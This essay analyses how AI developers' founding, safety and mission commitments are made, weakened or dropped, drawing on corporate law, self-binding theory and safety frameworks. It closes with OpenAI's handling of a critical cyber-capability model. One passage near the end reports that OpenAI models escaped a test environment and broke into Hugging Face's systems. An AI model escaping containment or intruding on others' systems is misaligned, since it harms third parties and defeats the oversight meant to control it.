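# Designing founding commitments for AI developers that stay credible

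## What founding commitments are and how they get dropped

A founding commitment is a promise about mission, safety or control that an AI developer makes when it starts up, or later adopts as a basic rule. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, put the long-term benefit of humanity into its legal statement of purpose. Several large developers promised to pause if their models became too dangerous.

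Developers have since scaled back or dropped many of these promises. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades nine developers. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

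The companies at issue are frontier developers, the few that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, gives the term a legal definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the act covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a model that takes a very large amount of computing power. The act separately defines a class of "large frontier developers".

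### Some corporate terms

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else's interests. In an ordinary American company, they owe this duty, for most purposes, to the stockholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to show how strongly this duty can constrain directors. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, according to Gadinis, they would have breached their duty by turning down his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

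A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its founding documents (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Directors do not have to put the public benefit first, but they must report on it to stockholders at least every two years. The Delaware Code, under which both Anthropic and OpenAI are registered, lets each company decide whether to publish that report and whether to have an outsider certify it.

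A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a business. A charity has no owners; its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, but controls it through the sole power to appoint and remove its directors, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Before OpenAI settled on this structure, campaigners feared that the charity would lose all control, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that this would breach the directors' duty to the public, the charity's beneficiaries.

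A safety framework is a published policy rather than a corporate form. It ties model capabilities to safeguards. For example, if a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer will add certain protections before releasing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that the first frameworks appeared in September 2023 and that, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk management is still voluntary.

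### Where a company writes the promise down

The same promise, in the same words, can be hard or easy to drop depending on the document it appears in. The most important factors are who must consent to a change and who has standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court). The table lists promises roughly from hardest to easiest to drop.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can sue over it |
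|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a state attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | The attorney general |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and the stockholders, by vote | Stockholders, subject to a minimum holding for a PBC's balancing duty; for a charity, mainly the attorney general |
| Contract with another company | Both parties together | Either party |
| Safety framework | The company | Nobody directly under the framework itself; in California, the attorney general under SB 53 |
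| Charter or statement of principles | The company's leaders | Nobody directly |
| Public statement or voluntary pledge | Whoever made it | Nobody directly |

Agreements with attorneys general come first on the list because the company cannot rewrite them alone and the other signatory is a law officer. OpenAI made two in 2025, with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, when it restructured.

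A certificate of incorporation is the document a company files with a state to come into existence. Lawyers also call it a "charter", but OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles on its website, not a filing of this kind. Amending a certificate takes a vote, so its strength depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic has already changed its public-benefit clause once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions use different wording. Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained the certificate from Delaware, noted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that it sets voting thresholds for changing the provisions on the trust that elects some of the directors. On matters that go to stockholders generally, the registration statement gives 50.1% of the votes to a company whose initial members are Anthropic's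 seven co-founders.

Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company trades on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The $2 million threshold is the lower one for any listed company worth more than $100 million, and many investors in a listed company of Anthropic's size could meet it. Customers, employees, and people whom the company's models might harm cannot sue unless they own enough stock.

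A contract lets the other party enforce a promise, but that party may be willing to waive it, and the people the promise was meant to protect usually have no say.

Safety frameworks used to be among the least binding commitments, along with speeches. SB 53 made them slightly more binding. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to CalMatters's summary, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance (Morrison Foerster, 2025). But it is mostly a transparency law, and developers still draft the commitments themselves.

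Promises to a government can be no more binding than a speech. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight commitments that the White House secured from fifteen companies in 2023. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another set, on internal controls and independent audits, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported as part of a self-regulatory approach. A plain announcement is even less binding, because the company can reverse it with another announcement. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November 2026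 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Even the loosest pledge can have some legal effect. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that spreads through voluntary pledges can become part of the legal standard of reasonable care. Wildeford makes this point in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, while conceding that a company can withdraw from such a pledge whenever it likes. Buyers and investors may also have a claim if a promise misled them.

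### Six ways to lose a pledge

Deletion is the easiest to spot. American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can hold them to it. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024. The 2023 text described the mission as building AI that "safely" benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 text omits both phrases and describes the mission in one sentence, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) connected the cut to OpenAI's conversion and to worries that investors would now come first. The change may be smaller than it looks, since the remaining sentence matches both the mission in the 2018 Charter and the purpose that the open letter quotes from OpenAI's articles of incorporation. Anthropic also deleted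 the pause clause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a different kind of document.

A company can also keep a promise but change the effect of its key term. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under OpenAI's earlier deal with Microsoft, its main investor, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. In 2025 the two companies changed the terms so that Microsoft's access to the models ran through 2032 whether or not they counted as AGI, and an expert panel had to verify any declaration. Transformer pointed out that nobody had said which definition the panel would use. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) records that the clause was gone by April 2026. Safety frameworks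 can narrow in a similar way. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

Replacement is harder to identify, because the old text may remain in place. The Charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting came with a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive set out five new principles, which contain no such promise. The closest statement in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) compared the two texts and noted the gap. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June 2026 names the five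 new principles as the guide to its work. It is unclear whether the 2018 promise is still in force.

Some promises include an exception that the developer can use later without breaking the promise. In its Charter, OpenAI committed to providing public goods and wrote that "today this includes publishing most of our AI research", but it warned in the same sentence that safety and security concerns would reduce publishing later. Less than a year later, OpenAI held back the full weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of GPT-2, an early text generator, without breaking or amending the Charter. In his 2026 principles, Altman described the nervousness behind that decision as misplaced in retrospect.

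In non-performance, a company leaves the wording of its commitment unchanged but doesn't do what it promised. In spring 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, a short public report on a model's abilities, limits and testing. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises made to the American government and at international summits. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the magazine that such failures were particularly disappointing because the same companies had volunteered to produce the reports. A late report is a milder breach than a missing one, and if the promise set no deadline, it can be hard to say when a delay becomes a breach.

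The last way to drop a commitment is to move the business into an entity that never made it and so can't be accused of breaking it. OpenAI's old structure capped investors' returns at 100 times their original investment, with any profit above that going to the nonprofit. Since the 2025 restructuring, the business has been in OpenAI Group PBC, whose investors hold ordinary shares with no cap. In exchange, the nonprofit got a large stake and a warrant for more shares.

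### Sincere, binding, credible

A pledge can be sincere, legally binding, or credible, and people often confuse the three. It is sincere if the people making it intend, at that moment, to keep it. It is legally binding if someone can get a court or regulator to enforce it. It is credible if outsiders have good reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so would hurt its business. Calling the 2026 White House pact "morally binding" blurs the first two, because it applies a legal word to a promise without legal force.

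Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", illustrates how a pledge can be sincere without being binding. Google printed it in the prospectus for its 2004 stock offering, and the founders may well have meant it. But it had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. Leadership also changes, and a later chief executive may not share the intentions of the people who made the pledge.

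A binding promise can exist without the other two. Suppose a company becomes a PBC only because the label attracts customers and staff. Its directors still owe the balancing duty, but they have wide room to decide what counts as a benefit and how to measure it, so an outsider could predict very little from the duty about whether the company would delay a profitable release. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

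A commitment can also be credible without being enforceable or motivated by safety. Suppose a developer that makes its money by selling access to its model promises never to publish the weights. No one could enforce this promise in court, and the developer might not care about safety at all, but people would still believe it because publishing the weights would give the product away.

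## The theory of self-binding, from Ulysses contracts to constitutions

Self-binding means deliberately limiting one's own later choices because one expects temptation or pressure to lead to a bad one. A promise to stop building a dangerous model is an attempt at self-binding by people who expect that rivals, investors or their own ambition will later push them to carry on. Theorists first studied self-binding in bargaining and weakness of will, and later extended the theory to governments.

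### Giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000, he forfeits $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

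The bet has a weak point, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. If the third party refuses, the seller will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing, so even a small sum is worth accepting. Schelling argued that most contractual commitments create a "transfer cost", which the parties can bargain away, rather than a "real cost". He suggested that the buyer either bet with so many people that gathering them all would be too expensive, or deal with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

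A contract might oblige an AI developer to pay a partner $5 billion if it drops a safety pledge. But if the partner would waive the payment in return for cheaper access to the next model, dropping the pledge would cost the developer only that discount.

Reputation can replace a contract, but according to Schelling, only if both the original position and the final outcome are publicly visible. A developer that promises to run certain tests in private therefore risks very little of its reputation. Loopholes also weaken a commitment, because the other side can see in advance how the speaker will excuse breaking it.

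Promises also need someone to receive them. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A corporation without it would struggle to borrow money. Schelling described this right as the power to make a commitment. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he came up with the idea in graduate school and then saw it applied during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. A contractor with no assets can't make use of the right, because a court could award damages and collect nothing. With most of the AI pledges described so far, the developer has plenty of assets, but nobody has standing to sue.

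### Ulysses and his crew

Schelling's buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over someone else, while Ulysses, in Homer's *Odyssey*, does it to protect himself from his own later actions. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his definition, as Verbeek (2007) sets it out, a person commits herself by acting now to remove at least one of her later options without adding any. Elster also required the binding to work through something outside the person's own head, such as a rope or another person, so a private resolution doesn't count. By this definition, a company that announces a pause but keeps the power to cancel it has not bound itself,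 because it has the same options as before, though cancelling may now be more embarrassing.

*Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of Elster's later book on self-binding, acknowledges that people usually have no motive to discard options. Ulysses has a special reason to do so. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, identifies two features that make his case clear-cut. Ulysses is lucid when he orders his crew to bind him and deranged when he tries to revoke the order, so there is little doubt which decision is better. The crew also exercise no judgment, because he has told them exactly what to do.

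Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust. Psychiatrists face this question with Ulysses contracts, in which a person tells others to hold her to an arrangement later, even over her objection. Someone with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that clinicians should admit her to hospital when she stops sleeping and starts spending wildly, whatever she says then. Dutch law has recognized such documents since 2008.

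In 2021 Tania Gergel and colleagues published an analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry* of 565 written answers from an online survey of people in Britain who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. About 82% endorsed self-binding directives, most of them because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Those who rejected or doubted the idea worried, among other things, about whether it would work in practice. The respondents were volunteers, and approving of a directive is easier than signing one and living under it. Still, the survey is fair evidence that many people who know the problem first-hand would accept coercion they had authorised in advance. Experiments with forfeitable deposits similarly show that some people will risk their own money to restrain themselves.

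A company is a harder case than a patient. Clinicians can recognize mania by signs that the patient helped to list. A chief executive who abandons an old safeguard will say that circumstances have changed, whether the real reason is commercial pressure or the discovery that the safeguard was useless, and no comparable signs distinguish the two.

### Time inconsistency

Self-binding can be valuable even when nobody is weak-willed or changes their goals. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best available policy at every moment than by following a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build.

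In an example with invented numbers, ten families would each gain $30,000 from living on the flood plain, but without a levee each would expect to lose $100,000 to floods. A levee would cost taxpayers $600,000. While the plain is empty, the government's best policy is to rule out a levee, so that nobody moves in or loses anything. But if all ten families do move in, a levee would prevent $1 million of flood damage, so the government builds it. The families can predict this. Each expects the others to come and taxpayers to pay for the levee, so all ten move in. Society then spends $600,000 to secure $300,000 of benefits, which leaves it $300,000 worse off than if the government had been unable to build.

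The government in this story is well informed and public-spirited throughout. Its problem is that people act on what they expect it to do later, and by then they have already acted. The Nobel committee's background paper (2004) for the prize Kydland and Prescott shared treats this time-consistency problem as the central insight of their article. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, which have no conflicting interests.

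Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone use it, but a government known for cancelling patents would soon have fewer inventions to share. A safety pledge can fail in the same way. Cautious researchers might join a new AI laboratory because it promises to stop at a certain danger level. Once they have built the model, the laboratory no longer needs the promise to recruit them. Even managers who made the promise sincerely may then think it best to release the model, although researchers who foresaw this would not have joined.

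Kydland and Prescott proposed choosing simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and making them slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for instance, that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. A delay helps because it stops policymakers from acting on the temptation of the moment.

### Entrenching a rule

Constitutions apply this remedy to whole countries through entrenchment, which makes some rules harder to change than ordinary ones. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law goes further and forbids amending a few principles, including human dignity. The idea is old. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who wrote that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods yet denied them the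 power to repeal established laws. He compared this to Ulysses, whose comrades obeyed him by refusing his later orders.

An ordinary legislature can't bind its successors just by declaring a statute permanent. Under the traditional British doctrine, each Parliament has full power, so a later act overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), landowners argued that later acts could not change the compensation terms set by a 1919 act. The Court of Appeal held that Parliament could not bind its successors in that way.

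Company law has a similar rule. In *Quickturn v Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defense that would have stopped a newly elected board from using one of its powers for six months. The court held that such a limit on a board's authority had to appear in the certificate of incorporation. A 2024 amendment to Delaware law gives companies more room to agree to such limits in contracts with stockholders. But if a board only passes a resolution never to release a certain kind of model, the next board can reverse it.

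The best-known historical case for entrenchment concerns the English crown's credit. In 1672 Charles II suspended repayment of much of his debt to London's bankers, and no court or assembly could make him pay. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the settlement after the revolution of 1688 let the king borrow more because he could no longer default on his own. Parliament now controlled taxation and watched over spending, and the crown lost the power to dismiss judges at will. By their figures, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by the late 1730s.

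Critics accept the change in institutions but doubt its effects. Gregory Clark (1996) found no visible break around 1688 in private returns on land and other assets. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after the revolution, which counts against the claim that a new constitution had reassured lenders. David Stasavage argued that the composition of Parliament mattered more than its formal powers, and that the crown's credit improved when the Whigs, the party with close ties to its creditors, were securely in power.

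Stasavage's point applies well to AI companies. Requiring another body's consent protects a promise only if that body would lose if the promise were broken. If an AI developer needs its investors' approval to weaken a safety rule, and the investors would profit from weakening it, the approval requirement does little to protect the rule.

### Binding other people

In 1979, Elster interpreted periodic elections as the electorate's way of protecting itself from its own impulsiveness. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with a remark that changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and added that Ulysses constrained others too, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. In *My Most Regretted Statements*, Elster (2017) says that no electorate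 ever bound itself in this way, and suggests that a false analogy between individuals and groups may have misled him.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, turned the same gap into an objection to constitutional rights that judges enforce against legislatures. As Kis reconstructs it, Waldron's argument starts from the fact that citizens disagree in good faith and go on disagreeing. Ulysses at the mast is out of his mind, but a later majority that reads a right differently from its grandparents has only reached another view. Entrenching the older view therefore settles a live disagreement by force, in favor of whoever wrote first. Waldron also argued that judges have to interpret the abstract clauses they apply, unlike a crew following exact orders, and that a delay would guard against a passing panic while leaving the majority in charge.

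Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. His answer, in Kis's summary, is that a crowd of individuals can't decide anything until it has a settled way of deciding, so rules of procedure give later generations a power they would otherwise lack. Waldron replied that settling a procedure in advance is different from ruling out particular decisions. Kis thinks they are less different than Waldron suggests, because some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, and perfectly rational people can have reason to bind themselves to the better one. He also points out that Waldron's objections count against elected assemblies, which Waldron wants to defend, since representatives also disagree with their voters and use their own judgment.

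Other replies offer a different account of what a binding is for. Waluchow (2005), in *Constitutions as Living Trees*, finds "considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor" if the people bind themselves out of humility about their own judgment and if courts develop the meaning of rights case by case. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, argues that legislatures and courts should both hold vetoes, because failing to protect a fundamental right is usually worse than protecting it too much. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that a real commitment must be self-imposed.

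Waldron is right that calling a constitutional rule "self-binding" doesn't justify imposing it on people who never agreed to it. His objection is weaker against outside checks on an AI developer. Waldron (2006) bases his case against judicial review on four assumptions, the first being that democratic institutions are in good working order. A corporate board is not a democratic assembly, and the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote on it, so overruling the board doesn't take an equal voice away from them. Fallon's argument, however, applies easily to AI developers. If releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one, that is a reason to give each of two separate bodies the power to block a release.

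### Who binds whom in a company

Founders hold all the shares when they incorporate a company, so they can write almost any rule they like. Later investors read the rule and decide what the shares are worth with it in place. Because they chose to buy, they have a weaker complaint than citizens do about being bound by past decisions. Later directors inherit the rule with the job, and some employees joined because of it. The public, which the rule is supposed to protect, isn't a party to it and usually can't enforce it.

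Seip's remark fits much of this, because a structure that keeps the founders in control restrains investors and leaves the founders about as free as they were. At Anthropic, the co-founders' company holds a narrow majority of the general stockholder vote, so requiring stockholder approval restrains outside investors far more than it restrains the co-founders, as long as the co-founders agree with one another. This may be good for safety if the co-founders are wiser than the market, but it relies on trust in particular people rather than on self-binding. Founders bind themselves only when they give a veto to someone they can't replace or overrule.

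Employees resemble Ulysses' crew, because an order to release a model takes effect only if they carry it out. But Ulysses plugged his crew's ears so that the Sirens' song couldn't tempt them. Employees who own stock in the company can be tempted, because a release that raises the share price makes them richer too.

The original promise may also have been a mistake. OpenAI's Charter left room for the company to publish less of its research. If it had irrevocably promised to publish everything, OpenAI would later have had to choose between breaking its word and releasing work it considered dangerous. Rigid promises are safest when founders can be confident that a later wish to change course will come from temptation, and AI changes so fast that they often can't be confident of this.

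One solution, which comes from Kis, is to bind the company to a procedure instead of a result. The founders could let an independent body decide whether a model is safe enough, rather than fix the safety measures permanently. That body could correct old errors, but it could also make new ones, and its members would have to exercise judgment, which is what troubled Waldron about judges. Canada's constitution instead lets legislatures openly override certain rights for five years at a time, after which they must renew the override or let it lapse. Both approaches leave room to learn, but that flexibility also makes excuses easier, which is partly why people still dispute whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ever tied the company "to the mast".

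### The cheapest exit

These ideas combine into a simple test. Take a developer that cares only about its own interests, and suppose that a pledge has begun to hurt. The developer has three options:

- It can keep the pledge and gain nothing.
- It can break the pledge and hope to get away with it. This brings the gain from breaking, G, minus the expected penalty, qL. Here q is the probability that someone notices, proves and acts on the breach, and L is what the developer then loses in money, power or reputation.
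- It can change or withdraw the pledge openly under its own rules. This brings G minus the amendment cost, A, which includes lost reputation.

Keeping the pledge is the best of the three only if breaking and amending would both leave the developer worse off. That requires G − qL < 0 and G − A < 0, or, put together:

G < qL and G < A

The strength of the pledge is therefore the smaller of qL and A. Adding to the larger one achieves nothing.

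Suppose a developer promises never to release a model that fails a certain safety test, and agrees to pay $5 billion if it does. An outside auditor gives a breach a 30% chance of being discovered and leading to payment, so the expected penalty is $1.5 billion. That is more than the $400 million that releasing a failed model would bring in, but the board can delete the promise by majority vote, at a cost of about $50 million in lawyers' fees and bad press. It does so, and the developer releases the model without paying the penalty. The table shows this pledge under several changes. All the figures are invented.

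| Situation | G | qL | A | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pledge | $400m | $1.5bn | $50m | Amends, then releases |
| Penalty doubled to $10bn | $400m | $3bn | $50m | Amends, then releases |
| Original penalty, but amendment needs an outsider's consent | $400m | $1.5bn | $900m | Keeps the pledge |
| The same, after a rival pulls ahead | $2bn | $1.5bn | $900m | Amends, then releases |
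| The same, with amendment almost impossible | $2bn | $1.5bn | $10bn | Releases in breach |

Doubling the penalty has no effect, because the developer was never going to pay it. Making amendment harder works until competition raises the gain from escaping the commitment. A determined developer then looks for another way out. In the last row, amending is too difficult, so the developer breaks the commitment and risks being caught by the auditor.

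The test also distinguishes the ways pledges by OpenAI, Google and others have failed. A developer that deletes or replaces a promise has amended it and loses A, while one that fails to perform has breached it and faces an expected loss of qL. Redefining a key term usually lowers q, because a breach is harder to prove once the term has no fixed meaning. An exception in the original text lets the developer gain G and lose almost nothing, since using it is neither a breach nor an amendment. If the third party who is owed the penalty in Schelling's account will waive it for little in return, whatever the developer gives for the waiver counts toward A, however large L is.

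The inequality leaves out conscience, among other things. Some people keep promises because they made them, and a chief executive of this kind may hold to a pledge that fails the test. The inequality also covers staff loyalty only in part. If researchers would resign over a broken promise, their departure is a loss that belongs in L, or in A if they would also resign over an open amendment. But they may instead refuse to carry out an order that would break the promise, and then the developer never gets G.

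An executive who decides on a release can also have a very different G and L from the company's, because she may receive a bonus for the release and leave before any penalty falls due. Limited liability caps L at what the company owns, however many people its model harms. Treating the penalty as q times L assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk, but a cautious board might give up a large gain to avoid a small chance of ruin.

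Finally, founders have to set q, L and A years before anyone knows G. A pledge not to release a failed model requires little sacrifice while the company has no model worth releasing. The sacrifice grows as the company succeeds and its rivals progress.

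## Writing triggers and definitions that show when a pledge is broken

The chance, q, that someone proves a breach and acts on it depends partly on how the developer words its pledge. Nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to "proceed responsibly". A promise to run a particular test before a particular date is easier to check.

Most safety frameworks try to get this precision from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment, because those who expect a long wait also expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

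### From a capability test to a safeguard

Karnofsky's main example concerns a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. His trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, he suggests that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance is one above 10%. He leaves the threshold for "catastrophic" open.

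The most direct test would be to recruit people like this, give the model to half of them, and count how many in each group built a weapon. Nobody could run that experiment, so developers need substitutes. Volunteers could attempt similarly difficult laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could play the model's part in a chat with novices, which would show where they get stuck and supply questions for automated tests. The cheapest option is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was also the most common approach when Karnofsky wrote.

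Answering quiz questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on a quiz is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Quiz results therefore become inconclusive more often as models improve. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, since a low score may only reflect poor prompting.

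Once a model reaches the trigger, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A red team (people whose job is to attack the safeguard) tests the first requirement by trying to extract the advice, and the developer meets it only if the team can't. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not release or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development before the model reaches the trigger.

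### The parts of a checkable clause

A clause that outsiders can check has seven parts. If any part is missing, the developer can avoid acting without clearly breaking its word.

| Part | What it settles | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured condition | What must be true before the duty applies | Everyone argues about what "dangerous" means |
| Named test | How anyone finds out | The developer picks a test that its model will do badly on |
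| Decider | Whose finding counts | Two teams disagree, and management follows the convenient one |
| Deadline | When the test and the response are due | The developer releases the model and tests it later |
| Default | What happens if the result is unclear | Doubt counts in favor of release |
| Required act | What the developer must do or stop doing | Any small improvement counts as "stronger safeguards" |
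| Duration | How long the duty lasts and what ends it | A pause ends after a weekend |

Karnofsky's example has a condition, some possible tests, a required act and an end point, and his buffer is a partial default. He leaves whoever adopts the commitment to choose who decides and set the deadlines. Real frameworks have had larger gaps. Google DeepMind's first framework, as Karnofsky noted, listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

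### The Charter's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years only as a "typical" trigger.

Suppose a rival's chief executive announces that AGI is 18 months away. To show that OpenAI must stop, someone would first have to establish that the rival's chance of success is above 50%. The announcement may be a sales pitch, and the best evidence, the rival's unreleased models and training plans, is secret. They would also need an agreed way to measure "most economically valuable work", the core of the Charter's definition of AGI. Then they would have to show that the rival is ahead of OpenAI and that it is safety-conscious, which most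 developers would claim to be.

Even if the evidence supported all of this, OpenAI could reply that the case was not typical. The rival would also have to sign any agreement, and the Charter has no rule for what happens if talks fail. The clause has a rough condition and a rough act, but none of the other five parts. It is hard to think of evidence that would prove a breach, other than an internal memo in which OpenAI's leaders agreed that a rival qualified and decided to carry on anyway.

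The promise may still have some legal weight. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general require the operating company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm it still stands by the stop-and-assist clause and describe how it has prepared to carry it out. But an attorney general trying to enforce the clause would face the same problems of proof.

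### The missing safeguards for Critical capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has much more exact conditions. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

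OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards for Critical models. The rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified some, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, pointed out at the time that these safeguards were missing. This left OpenAI to decide both when the halt would start and when it would end. Its internal Safety Advisory Group would judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, using test results and "holistic judgment", and its leaders would make the final decision on whether the safeguards were good enough.

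The problem arose in practice less than sixteen months later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

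OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to a separate incident, in which other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework's halt requirement therefore does not fully explain the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the large run restarted on 28 August. In the same post, dated 1 September, the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

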